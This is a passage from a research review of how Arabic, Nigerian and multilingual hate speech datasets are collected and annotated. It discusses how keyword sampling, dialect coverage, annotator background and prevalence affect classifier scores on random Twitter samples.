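They also expect classifiers trained on L-HSAB to do poorly on Syrian, Jordanian and Palestinian posts, but they didn't test this. They trained and tested only on L-HSAB, where a simple method based on word counts had the best F1, 0.72.

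### Balancing the dialects by hand

ADHAR is the most deliberate attempt to control the mix of Arabic varieties. It has 4,240 tweets about nationality, religion, ethnicity or race, written in MSA and in Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi (North African west of Egypt) Arabic. The team aimed for at least 200 tweets for each combination of variety and subject, split about evenly between hateful and harmless.

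The team wrote 10 to 20 search words for each combination, including local insults, and paired general insults such as "dog" and "donkey" with the names of groups. To find tweets in a particular dialect, it also searched for everyday words found only in that dialect, such as the local words for "what" and "I want", much as ELDA's collectors used common words to find Arabizi.

The Maghrebi tweets are balanced in total, but not within every dialect. The Moroccan tweets are almost evenly divided, with 156 hateful and 158 harmless. But the Algerian tweets are 202 hateful and 101 harmless, and the Tunisian tweets are 35 hateful and 119 harmless. A classifier could reduce its errors by treating Algerian words as a sign of hate and Tunisian words as a sign of harmlessness.

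ADHAR is also cleaner than real social media. The team required correct spelling, valid grammar and clearly hateful or clearly harmless content, and removed tweets that the annotators agreed were unclear. This probably helps explain the very high agreement between annotators (0.95, where 1 is perfect) and the 94% accuracy of its best classifier.

### What the existing Arabic corpora cover

Few Arabic corpora have even this much control. *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023) reviewed 54 available Arabic datasets of toxic language, a category that includes hate speech, insults and harmful misinformation.

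| Variety | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Mixed | 37 |
| Algerian | 5 |
| Lebanese | 3 |
| Gulf, including Saudi | 3 |
| Egyptian | 2 |
| MSA only | 2 |
| Moroccan | 1 |
| Tunisian | 1 |

Bensalem and colleagues used the label "mixed" for every dataset that neither targets one dialect nor consists wholly of MSA, so it doesn't mean that anyone balanced the dialects or even recorded them. The two MSA datasets hold tweets from news agencies and artificial sentences for testing language models. Neither contains ordinary people's posts, which fits the division between formal and everyday Arabic.

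The number of datasets for a dialect is a poor measure of how well they cover it. Algeria has the most datasets, but the majority include Arabizi, and one deals only with African refugees.

Newer resources inherit these gaps. *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) took 10,500 harmful posts from a collection of ten older corpora, including L-HSAB, MLMA and the corpus by Albadi and colleagues. Two language models rewrote each post politely in MSA, Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic, but not in Maghrebi. The rewrites add dialects but no new subjects, since an insult to a Lebanese politician is still about Lebanese politics when rewritten in Egyptian.

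Using a classifier to find posts doesn't remove the problem either. Zaghouani and Biswas used one for a corpus of 10,000 tweets but didn't label the dialects, so nobody can tell which dialects' insults it missed. They say the missing labels reduce their models' performance, but they report no test of this.

### Training on one dialect and testing on another

Charfi and colleagues trained a small neural network on the ADHAR tweets in one variety of Arabic and tested it on the tweets in the others. The table shows its accuracy; guessing would score about 0.50.

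| Trained on | Tested on Egyptian | Tested on Gulf | Tested on Levantine | Tested on Maghrebi | Tested on MSA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 | | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gulf | 0.74 | | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| MSA | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 | | 0.73 |
| Levantine | 0.73 | 0.82 | | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Egyptian | | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The scores average 0.73, while the same kind of network scored 0.90 after training on all five varieties together. The unfamiliar dialect can't account for all of that difference, because these networks were also trained on only about a quarter as many tweets. Separating the two effects would require scores from networks trained and tested on a single variety, which the team doesn't report.

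Similarity between dialects explains only part of the pattern. Gulf and Levantine classifiers did well on each other's tweets, as one would expect of neighbouring regions. But classifiers trained on Maghrebi tweets performed best on average, even though Charfi and colleagues note that people in the Gulf hardly understand Moroccan or Algerian. The Maghrebi training data came from four countries, and its variety may have helped. Shared search words may have helped too, since the team looked for the same four subjects everywhere.

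### Moroccan prompts in an August 2026 benchmark

*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison, but of requests to language models rather than social media posts. Annotators wrote 24,051 safe and unsafe prompts in MSA and five dialects. The team then trained MARBERTv2, a language model pretrained on about a billion Arabic tweets, to recognise unsafe prompts and identify the type of harm.

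| Variety | Prompts | Safe or unsafe, macro-F1 | Type of harm, macro-F1 | Type of harm, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 11,619 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 93% |
| Syrian | 5,190 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 90% |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 81% |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 95% |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 88% |
| Algerian | 984 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 81% |

Moroccan Arabic has the lowest scores on both tasks, although the dataset has more than twice as many Moroccan prompts as Algerian ones. Zaghouani and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data was sufficient and that MARBERTv2's original training probably included too little Maghrebi Arabic, but the makeup of the dataset suggests other explanations.

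All the safe Algerian and Palestinian prompts are about adult content, and none of the unsafe ones are. A classifier could therefore separate safe from unsafe prompts in these dialects by topic alone. The safe Moroccan prompts deal with self-harm, harm to others and harassment, as many of the unsafe ones do, so the classifier has to separate them by the writer's intent. Syrian and MSA prompts include this harder comparison and still score 0.96, but they have two to five times as much data, so a shortage of Moroccan examples remains a possible cause.

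The 0.69 for type of harm may partly come from how macro-F1 averages the scores for seven categories. No Moroccan prompts are about adult content, so if the classifier put even one Moroccan prompt in that category, the category would typically count as zero. An average of 0.80 over the other six would then become 0.80 × 6/7 = 0.69. The 0.80 would put Moroccan level with Algerian, which has the same accuracy.

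Even then, both would be well below MSA, Egyptian and Syrian. But the benchmark provides little evidence about hate speech, because it has no safe prompts in that category and so can't show whether a classifier wrongly flags harmless Moroccan sentences that resemble hate.

### Sexist comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic

In *What Majority Labels Hide* (November 2026), Bazaid and Zubiaga used real comments and got a different ranking. Their dataset has 6,731 YouTube comments, each labelled by three native speakers of its dialect. To avoid favouring explicit abuse, they searched for videos on subjects such as marriage, work and inheritance, and chose 68 whose main speakers used the target dialect. They then used a language model to find comments likely to be sexist, and over-represented these in the sample.

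Choosing videos by dialect worked fairly well. The annotators rejected 739 of about 7,470 comments, or 10%, because they weren't in the expected dialect.

The researchers trained a word-count classifier and two Arabic language models, AraBERT and MARBERT, on each dialect. They gave the other five models only instructions and a few examples. The table shows macro-F1 scores.

| System | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
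|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.686 | 0.563 | 0.728 |
| MARBERT | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.743 |
| AraBERT | 0.758 | 0.732 | 0.776 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.782 | 0.737 | 0.837 |
| ALLaM | 0.688 | 0.605 | 0.712 |
| Fanar | 0.670 | 0.506 | 0.675 |
| Jais-2 | 0.677 | 0.558 | 0.622 |
| Atlas-Chat | 0.676 | 0.577 | 0.742 |

Egyptian was the hardest dialect for every system except MARBERT, and Moroccan was often the easiest. A lack of data alone is unlikely to explain this, because language technology generally covers Egyptian better than Moroccan. Bazaid and Zubiaga checked whether the Egyptian test set had a different mix of sexist and disputed comments, but this accounted for at most 0.027 of the gaps, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.17. How dialectal the comments were didn't explain most of the gap either.

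The word-count classifier scored far lower on Egyptian than on the other two dialects, even though it had no exposure to any dialect before training and was trained on about the same number of comments in each. So at least some of the difficulty probably lies in the Egyptian comments or their labels, rather than in what large models learned beforehand. The lower share of sexist comments in Egyptian may also have lowered the classifier's score.

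Adding data from other dialects made little difference. AraBERT scored 0.771 when trained on all three dialects together and 0.761 when a separate version was trained on each. This is consistent with the ADHAR result, because the training data here always included the dialect being tested.

The systems also made different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag harmless comments, including religious advice about modesty, such as a comment that the headscarf is an obligation. Of 89 harmless comments that it wrongly flagged and both trained models got right, 35 were advice of this kind, and all three annotators had judged 23 of those 35 not sexist. AraBERT and MARBERT more often missed sexism without insults, such as the statement that a wife's duty is obedience. A slur list would have found few comments of either kind, so a corpus built from one would have hidden both kinds of error.

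### Annotators who know the dialect, and still disagree

Almost 60% of the studies in the review by Bensalem and colleagues don't mention whether the annotators knew the dialects in their data. Many others describe them only as native Arabic speakers, which doesn't rule out, for example, a Saudi annotator labelling Algerian insults. ADHAR had three annotators for five varieties of Arabic, and some of them knew a dialect through long exposure rather than as native speakers.

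Bazaid and Zubiaga's first pilot required only that participants live in the right country. Some participants' labels differed markedly from the rest, including those of one person with another nationality. The researchers therefore also required the right nationality and country of birth.

Even these annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments. The three Moroccans each labelled between 33% and 55% of the same comments sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra's high Moroccan score depends partly on who these annotators were. On the test comments, it agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two who used the label often, but only 73% of the time with the third. The model could have scored much lower on the same comments if the panel had included two people like the third.

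Each dialect had its own annotators, so the study can't show whether a dialect was difficult or its annotators were strict or lenient. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have new Egyptian annotators relabel a sample of the Egyptian comments, and to have each dialect's annotators judge comments in the other dialects.

### Missing data, wrong search words or wrong labels

A low score for Moroccan posts could have three causes, and each needs a different remedy.

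If the classifier has seen too little Moroccan Arabic, more labelled Moroccan posts should raise the score, even if they come from the same search. Researchers can test this by training on increasing amounts of data while keeping the labels and the test set fixed. The results in ADHAR and ArabicDialectSafety fit this explanation, but neither team ran that test.

If a word list misses some kinds of Moroccan hate speech, collecting more posts with the same list won't add them. To measure what it misses, a team would have to label Moroccan posts that the list didn't find. None of the three studies that report scores by dialect did this, so their scores show how classifiers handle text that someone found or wrote, but not how much hate speech a word list misses.

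If the annotators misread the dialect, the labels are wrong no matter how many posts the team collects. Having native speakers of the dialect relabel some of the posts would reveal the errors.

The causes can also reinforce each other. A team without a Moroccan member is likely to choose poor search words and then misjudge the posts those words return.

### What users and moderators in the Maghreb report

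Platforms face the same problems when they moderate posts. For her 2024 report, Elswah interviewed 14 people, including six current or former content moderators and six people who had worked on policy, safety or research at Meta, TikTok, YouTube or Twitter. She also held five focus groups and surveyed 111 internet users in Tunisia, Morocco and Algeria.

Platforms have their own slur lists. The interviewees said Meta kept one for each country, while TikTok kept one for each region and grouped Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania and Libya together. A regional list can't easily handle a word that is an insult in only one of those countries. A moderator described having to update the slur spreadsheet while the company's interpretation of its policies kept changing.

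Country lists don't help much if the person applying them doesn't know the dialect. Moderators at both companies said they received posts from anywhere in the Arab world, whatever dialect they spoke. One said most errors came from not understanding the language. A TikTok moderator also had to review about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each.

Researchers who build the automated systems described similar weaknesses, saying that some annotators of Maghrebi data didn't speak Maghrebi dialects and that models for Moroccan or Algerian did worse than those for MSA. Content creators had noticed Instagram instantly hiding comments with *Allāhu akbar* ("God is the greatest"), which people use in prayer and to express joy, but which also appears in terrorist videos. One researcher suggested that nobody on the team had known enough to object during training. Haj Ahmed and colleagues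 describe a similar error with *shahīd* ("martyr"), a term of honour that moderation systems have often treated as support for terrorism. Both expressions belong to the religious vocabulary that all Arabic speakers share, so systems that ignore context can misclassify posts even when the wording isn't specific to a dialect.

In the survey, 41% of respondents said a platform had removed or restricted something they had posted, and most of those blamed politics. 74% had reported someone else's post, and about half of them were dissatisfied with the response. The survey is small and nobody checked the posts, so it can't show how many of these decisions were wrong or how many resulted from dialect.

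## Tests on random samples of Twitter

The studies of Arabic dialects tested classifiers on posts that researchers had sought out or on prompts written for the tests. A random sample also lets researchers measure how common hate speech is and how well a classifier performs on everything else people post.

### One day of tweets

For *HateDay* (2024, revised June 2025), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues drew 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 for each of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. The 240,000 tweets come from an archive of everything published on Twitter in the 24 hours to the afternoon of 21 September 2022, about 375 million posts by 40 million users. The team left out retweets.

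Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral and named the targets of the hateful ones. All three chose the same label for 93.4% of the tweets, but the great majority of tweets are neutral, which makes high agreement easier to reach. If any annotator labelled a tweet hateful, all three reviewed it again with an expert.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share was 1.7% for India, 1.0% for German, 0.3% for both Indonesian and Nigeria, and 0.2% for Kenya. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones.

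The most common targets were political, ethnic and gender groups. HateDay counts attacks on political groups, such as a German tweet that calls the Greens vermin, as hate speech. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, dominated in India, and hatred based on caste appeared only there. The Arabic sample contained no political hate, while L-HSAB, the Levantine corpus, is full of tweets about one Lebanese politician, and the Arabic part of the MLMA corpus includes a lot of political abuse. The Arabic sample probably has only about 50 to 100 hateful tweets, so a target that makes up a few percent of Arabic hate could be missing by chance. Still, political abuse seems to be prominent in those two corpora largely because of how their creators found tweets.

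### Scores on three kinds of test

Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, the most downloaded open hate speech models for each language, and small versions of two general language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. Each classifier ranked the handwritten HateCheck cases, the random tweets, and a tenth of the academic corpora available in the language. Average precision across all classifiers, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic corpora and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table gives Perspective's scores.

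| Language | Academic corpora | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| Turkish (not supported by Perspective) | 31.4% | | 6.5% |

Classifiers score no higher on random English tweets than on random Arabic ones. The gap between scores on academic datasets and scores on random tweets is much larger for English, but only because the English scores on academic datasets are so high. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how well a classifier handles a language.

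Scores on HateCheck are high partly because hate is common in it. The English original, *HateCheck* (2020), has 18 types of hateful case and 11 harmless types. If every type had the same number of cases, a random ranking would score about 62%. Llama 3.1's score of 76.4% on the Arabic cases is therefore modest. On random Arabic tweets, it scored 1.2%.

The academic scores for Arabic and French come from collections of very different sizes. The *arabic hate speech superset* holds 449,078 posts, most of them from the large corpus of tweets from Jordanian cities. The French collection that Tonneau published holds about 18,000.

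### Average precision falls when hate is rarer

Like precision, average precision depends on prevalence. To calculate it, one goes down the ranking from the highest score and, each time recall rises, multiplies the rise by the precision at that point:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Rₙ is the recall and Pₙ is the precision after step n. As an example, two hypothetical classifiers each give every post either a high or a low score.

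| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts with a high score | 60% | 25% |
| Other posts with a high score | 13% | 0.1% |
| Average precision if 20% of posts are hateful | 40% | 40% |
| Average precision if 0.7% of posts are hateful | 2% | 16% |

In a corpus of 10,000 posts, 2,000 of them hateful, classifier A gives high scores to 1,200 hateful posts and 1,040 others, so precision among the high-scoring posts is 54%. Finding the other 40% of the hateful posts requires including the whole corpus, where precision is 20%. Average precision is therefore 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.40, or 40%. If only 70 of the 10,000 posts are hateful, the classifier gives high scores to 42 hateful posts and 1,291 others. Precision among the high-scoring posts drops to 3%, and average precision drops to 2%.

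Only the prevalence changed in this example. The average fall in HateDay, from 40% to 9.4%, lies between the falls of the two invented classifiers. Low prevalence alone could produce a fall of that size, so we can't tell from the averages how much keyword-based sampling contributed.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could randomly delete hateful posts from the academic corpora until they were as rare as on Twitter, and then score the classifiers again. The French sample of 1,800 posts is too small for this, because only about ten hateful posts would remain.

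### Why the French score barely drops

By this arithmetic, Perspective's French score should have fallen sharply. Suppose a fifth of the French academic posts are hateful. A classifier that scores 40% on them loses least at low prevalence if it ranks a quarter of the hateful posts above everything else and ranks the rest at random among the harmless ones. Even then, its score would drop to about 26% if 1% of tweets were hateful, but Perspective scored 37.7%. A classifier that ranked posts equally well in both sets could reach that score only if less than about 5% of the academic posts were hateful, which would be unusual for corpora built to contain hate.

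Perspective probably separated hateful from harmless posts better on the random French tweets than in the French corpora. One likely reason is that most random tweets share no insults or topics with hateful posts, while the harmless posts found by a keyword search do. The labels may also be more consistent, since HateDay uses a single definition and the French collection merges five corpora. French also has the fewest offensive tweets per hateful tweet, so a classifier has fewer insults to confuse with hate.

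These advantages didn't help every classifier. The best open French model fell from 35.7% to 16%, Llama 3.1 from 33.5% to 7.3%, and Aya 23 from 37.1% to 5.3%. Only Perspective had a small drop, so that drop is weak evidence that French corpora resemble French Twitter. More likely, the rarity of hate speech lowered Perspective's score and the easier harmless tweets raised it by almost as much.

### Which errors point to the training data

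The three scores in each row of the table come from the same trained classifier, so they differ mainly because the test posts differ. The classifiers' mistakes on random tweets are better clues to what the classifiers learned.

The most visible mistake was ranking offensive tweets as hate. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-ranked tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, and in five samples, including Arabic and English, these outnumbered the hateful tweets. This is partly because offensive tweets are much more common than hateful ones. Perspective is also designed to detect toxicity, so it would rank plain insults highly whatever posts it was trained on. A slur search isn't an obvious cause, since it returns many offensive posts that a team can label as not hateful.

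Other errors seem to come from relying on single words. Classifiers gave high scores to tweets that quoted hate, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. They also gave a high score to a Portuguese tweet containing "noggers", gamer slang for "disappointing", apparently because the word resembles a slur. Keyword corpora can encourage this reliance, but a classifier could also learn it from other corpora.

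Some highly ranked tweets were replies that named a group and might have been hateful in context, but the annotators couldn't see the rest of the conversation. Better training posts wouldn't solve this problem, because the text of these replies isn't enough to determine the label.

Tonneau and colleagues examined hateful tweets that the best classifier had left out of its top 1%. Attacks on political groups were over-represented among them in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in 7. The researchers link this to a mismatch between the targets that academic training corpora cover and those that people attack on Twitter.

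The mismatch on politics arises partly because most definitions of hate speech leave out political affiliation, so a classifier trained under them learns not to flag insults to the Greens. Nearly every definition includes gender, so the missed sexism is better evidence that the corpora contain too little of it. But a classifier would also miss sexism if annotators had labelled it merely offensive, as Davidson and colleagues' annotators tended to. To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers could add sexist posts to the training data, keep the labelling rules fixed and test again on the same random tweets.

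The Indonesian results also suggest that some models learned patterns specific to their training corpora. On the academic posts, the open model scored 90.2% and Perspective 65.5%, but on random tweets the open model scored 3.5% and Perspective 11.1%. The open model may have been trained on some of the academic test posts. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a change in the prevalence of hate speech can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

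### The 2026 audit

Most of the HateDay researchers also worked on *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, which uses 540,000 tweets from the same day as HateDay's. For each language and country, the team drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with probability proportional to the likes, replies and shares they had received about ten minutes after posting. Only the random tweets can be used to estimate prevalence, which averaged 0.29% across the eight languages.

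| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Prevalence | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28% |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8% |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 8% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21% |

Perspective had the best score in every language. The prevalence of hate speech can't explain the order of the scores, since Portuguese has the least hate speech and the third-highest score, while Turkish has the second-most hate speech and the lowest score.

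Even the ranking of languages by prevalence of hate can be misleading in a keyword corpus. In the MLMA corpus, the share of hateful tweets in French is less than half that in English or Arabic. In the random tweets, the French share is more than twice the Arabic share and three times the English one. Allowing for chance, the range for French (about 0.52% to 0.70%) doesn't overlap with the range for Arabic (0.20% to 0.32%). The comparison with MLMA is only rough, because the dates and definitions differ.

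The audit team also asked GPT-5.1, a language model from 2025, to label each tweet as hate or not. It achieved high recall only at very low precision, which is hard to avoid when hate is so rare. The instructions may have lowered precision further, because they told the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. The result comes from one model and one prompt, so it doesn't show how well newer models would do.

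The older classifiers were more useful for ranking than for yes-or-no decisions. On average, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If 29 of 10,000 tweets were hateful, a moderator would find about 14 of them by reading the 320 with the highest scores. About 4.5% of the tweets read would be hateful, compared with 0.29% for reading at random, but the other half of the hateful tweets would be among the 9,680 left unread.

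The first version of HateDay concluded that human review of flagged tweets would cost too much. The audit team concluded that such review is affordable, largely because the team aimed to reduce how often people see hate speech, so moderators can start with the tweets that attract attention. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had received no likes, replies or shares when the archive collected them. The team estimated that preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful English tweets would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

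The results for Arabic are weak, with a best average precision of 8%. The team estimates that Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar reduction in exposure. Much of that difference is due to volume, since Arabic accounts for 6.6% of original tweets and German for 0.7%. The Arabic labels are also less certain. Agreement between annotators (1 would be perfect) was 0.43 for Arabic, 0.51 for French and 0.62 for German. The team tried to recruit people from different dialect communities, but three annotators can't cover every dialect from Morocco to Iraq. Any insult they didn't recognise would lower the measured prevalence and could cause a correct detection to be counted as a false alarm.

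### Why 0.7% became 0.29%

The 0.7% and 0.29% figures come from the same day, but only the first includes political hate, such as a tweet calling the Greens vermin. The *HateDay* (2025) dataset card describes two labels in the expanded data, one for each figure. The label that excludes political hate follows Twitter's own policy.

The averages also cover different samples. HateDay's 0.7% includes the four countries, among them India at 1.7%, while the audit's 0.29% covers only the eight languages. But including the countries would barely change the audit's average, because its country samples average 0.27%.

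For the audit, the lead researcher also reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful and corrected labels that didn't fit the policy. These corrections probably contributed to the drop in prevalence in India, from 1.7% to 0.56%. Most of the Indian hate had been religious, which both definitions include, so removing political hate alone would have left at least 0.85%. Prevalence in the German sample fell from 1.0% to 0.25%, but political hate was common there, so the change in definition may account for more of the drop.

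Readers can't tell from the published averages how much each cause contributed. Researchers with access to the data could find out by counting the revised labels with and without political hate.

Changing so few labels also makes the classifier scores unstable. In the first version of HateDay, a model trained for Nigeria reached 30.9% on the Nigerian tweets. In the audit, the best score for Nigeria was 5%, from Perspective. Only 51 of the 30,000 Nigerian tweets are hateful under the newer labels, so a few dozen decisions about borderline tweets can change which classifier looks best.

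### Nine phrases in 375 million tweets

To check whether Twitter had removed the worst tweets within minutes, the audit team also searched the whole archive for nine phrases that call for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people, including the French *mort aux juifs* ("death to Jews"). The researchers read all 90 matches and judged only five to be real violent hate.

Precision was under 6%, even though the phrases were chosen because they seemed unambiguous. The few explicit phrases on the list also found only a tiny share of the violent hateful tweets posted that day in the eight languages, which the team estimates at about 11,000. The list was never meant to be complete.

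The list had English, French, German and Spanish phrases but no Arabic ones, although the archive has four times as many Arabic tweets as French ones. The team included a language only if it could produce a translation it was willing to defend.

### One day, one platform, one language per tweet

Tweets from a single day can over-represent whatever is in the news. On 21 September 2022, Russia announced a partial mobilisation for its war in Ukraine, so hostility towards Russians and Ukrainians may have been more common than usual. The confidence intervals account for chance in which tweets were drawn from that day, but not for differences between days.

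Twitter may also differ from other platforms, but studies of those rarely use comparable methods. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) uses an automated tool, the Weaponized Word, to count 3.7 million hateful messages among 110 million from Parler, or 3.4%. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) searches the 2,000 most reposted English posts on Bluesky from January to April 2026. One language model flagged 3.2% for explicit hate. After a second model and a person checked the candidates, three clearly hateful posts and three borderline ones remained. Popular posts aren't a random sample, and the second model missed two of the three hateful posts in a separate test. The gap between 3.2% and three posts mainly shows the risk of counting a model's flags as hate.

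Random samples also lose tweets over time. The original release of HateDay contained only tweet IDs, so other researchers had to download the texts again. Five months after the tweets appeared, 20% of the hateful ones in the audit's language samples were no longer available. Other tweets disappeared almost as often, which suggests that deletion shrinks a Twitter corpus more than it changes its share of hate. In Arabic, though, Twitter had suspended 27% of the users who hadn't posted hate but only 12% of those who had. Anyone who rebuilt the Arabic sample from its IDs would probably lose a larger share of the harmless tweets than of the hateful ones, and so slightly overestimate the prevalence of hate.

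The biggest limitation for code-switched posts is that the researchers sampled tweets by Twitter's language labels, which give each tweet only one language. A tweet that mixes French and Arabizi could end up in the French sample, or in none if Twitter labeled it as a language outside the study. The Arabic prevalence of 0.25% therefore mainly describes tweets in Arabic script.

The country samples don't fill this gap, because users in all four countries tweet mainly in English and the team could work out a location for only about a quarter of users. A better test would draw random tweets from users in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Lebanon, whatever language Twitter had assigned, and give them to annotators who read Arabic, French and English. The sample would have to be large. If 0.25% of the tweets were hateful and a tenth of those mixed languages, 30,000 tweets would include only seven or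 eight that were both hateful and mixed.

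## Trials of other ways to find posts for labelling

A random sample shows how common hate speech is, but it contains too little to train a classifier, and hardly any that mixes languages. Several teams have therefore tried to find hateful posts efficiently without relying only on a list of words. Most have used a classifier to select posts for people to label.

### A keyword search on Nigerian Twitter

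In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) compared a keyword search with a classifier-based method on the same collection of tweets. They downloaded 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. They drew two random samples of 100 million tweets from this collection, one to search for training tweets and the other for testing. The four annotators came from Hausa, Hausa-Fulani, Igbo and Yoruba backgrounds, and three of them labelled each tweet.

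For the keyword search, the team listed 89 hate words in English, Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. The words range from everyday insults such as "fool" and "useless" to words that fuse an insult with a group's name. The team also listed names for 12 groups, including Igbo people, Muslims and women. It took up to four tweets for each pairing of a group and a hate word, and up to 50 for each fused word. It added 50 random tweets that mentioned each group, so that a classifier would not treat a group's name as a sign of hate. About a third of the resulting 1,607 tweets were hateful.

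### Certainty sampling

In active learning, a classifier helps to choose the posts that people label next. Certainty sampling is a form of active learning that favours posts the classifier is most confident are hateful. The team worked in rounds:

1. Train a classifier on all the tweets labelled so far, starting with the keyword sample.
2. Have it score the 100 million tweets and rank them.
3. Label 100 tweets from the top 10% of the ranking.
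4. Add them to the training data and start again.

After 25 rounds the team had 2,405 tweets with a majority label, 25% of them hateful. To pick the 100 tweets for each round, it divided the top 10 million into five bands (ranks 1 to 1,000, then up to 10,000, and so on) and took the same number from each, so that less obvious cases could also be chosen. In the first 20 rounds, half of the tweets came from a separate ranking for offensive language.

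Harmless tweets near the top of the ranking are also worth labelling, because they show that the classifier has learned something wrong and their labels help to correct the error.

### Hate without a listed word

The team counted how many hateful tweets in each sample contained none of the seed keywords, meaning the words behind the keyword sample.

| Sample | Hateful tweets without a seed keyword |
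|---|---|
| Keyword search | 7.5% |
| Certainty sampling | 72.5% |
| 30,000 random test tweets | 93.8% |

The count probably covers only the hate words. Every tweet in the keyword sample contained a hate word or a group name, so counting both would have given 0% in the first row.

The last figure is based on about 48 hateful tweets, three of which contained a seed keyword. Allowing for chance, the true share without one could be from about 83% to 98%. Even at the low end, a search for these 89 words would miss more than four fifths of hateful tweets on Nigerian Twitter, although the list includes words as common as "stupid", "dog" and "idiot".

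The 72.5% overstates how independent certainty sampling was of the lists. In 10 of the 25 rounds, the team ranked only tweets that mentioned one of the 12 groups, so many of the tweets without a hate word must still contain a listed group name. The gain was also smaller when measured by the average distance between the embeddings of two hateful tweets, which was 0.139 in the keyword sample, 0.152 in the certainty sample and 0.172 in the random one. Certainty sampling closed about two fifths of the gap between the keyword and random samples.

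### What the extra variety did for classifiers

To compare the two training samples fairly, Tonneau and colleagues cut them to the same size and the same mix of labels. They then trained several language models on each and tested them on the random tweets. Training on the certainty sample gave consistently higher average precision. The gains were largest for models pretrained on little African text, such as BERTweet, which was pretrained on English tweets. A model that the team had pretrained on Nigerian tweets did better with the keyword sample, presumably because its pretraining had already covered much of the vocabulary missing from that sample.

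The team attributes the gains to greater variety among the hateful tweets, but the harmless tweets also differ, because certainty sampling collects those that an earlier classifier mistook for hate or offensive language. Swapping only the hateful tweets between the two samples, and then only the harmless ones, would show which difference contributes more to the gains.

The next table gives average precision for models trained on different data. The held-out tweets come from the same corpus as the training tweets. The top-scored test consists of tweets that ten classifiers ranked highly, and half of those tweets are hateful.

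| Model | Training data | Held-out | Top-scored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | US posts | 84.2% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| XLM-T | Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | 62.0% | 68.9% | 3.3% |
| XLM-T | Nigerian tweets about protests and an election | 70.5% | 63.7% | 1.9% |
| XLM-T | Keyword and certainty samples | 79.0% | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| BERTweet | Keyword and certainty samples | 83.6% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
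| NaijaXLM-T (pretrained on Nigerian tweets) | Keyword and certainty samples | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |

Much of the drop from held-out to random tweets comes from prevalence, which falls from over a quarter to 0.16%, so, as with HateDay, the drop alone can't show how much harm the sampling did. Comparisons within the last column are more informative because all the models were tested on the same tweets. The four XLM-T rows are the same model trained on different data. The version trained on US posts had the best held-out score of the four and the worst on random tweets.

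The model trained on US posts wrongly gave very high hate scores to tweets containing "Ya k\*ke", which means "how are you" in Hausa, because the second word is an antisemitic slur in English. The model trained on the Nigerian samples didn't make this error.

The random tweets also show a limit of certainty sampling. The team calculated that moderators would find 60% of the hate by reading the top 1% of tweets in the final ranking, and 76% by reading the top 10%. The other 24%, about 12 of the 48 hateful tweets, ranked below the top 10%. Certainty sampling took tweets only from the top 10%, so annotators would never see hate that the classifier consistently ranked lower, however many rounds the team ran. A different model chose the training tweets, so the share it missed may have been different.

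### Pooling

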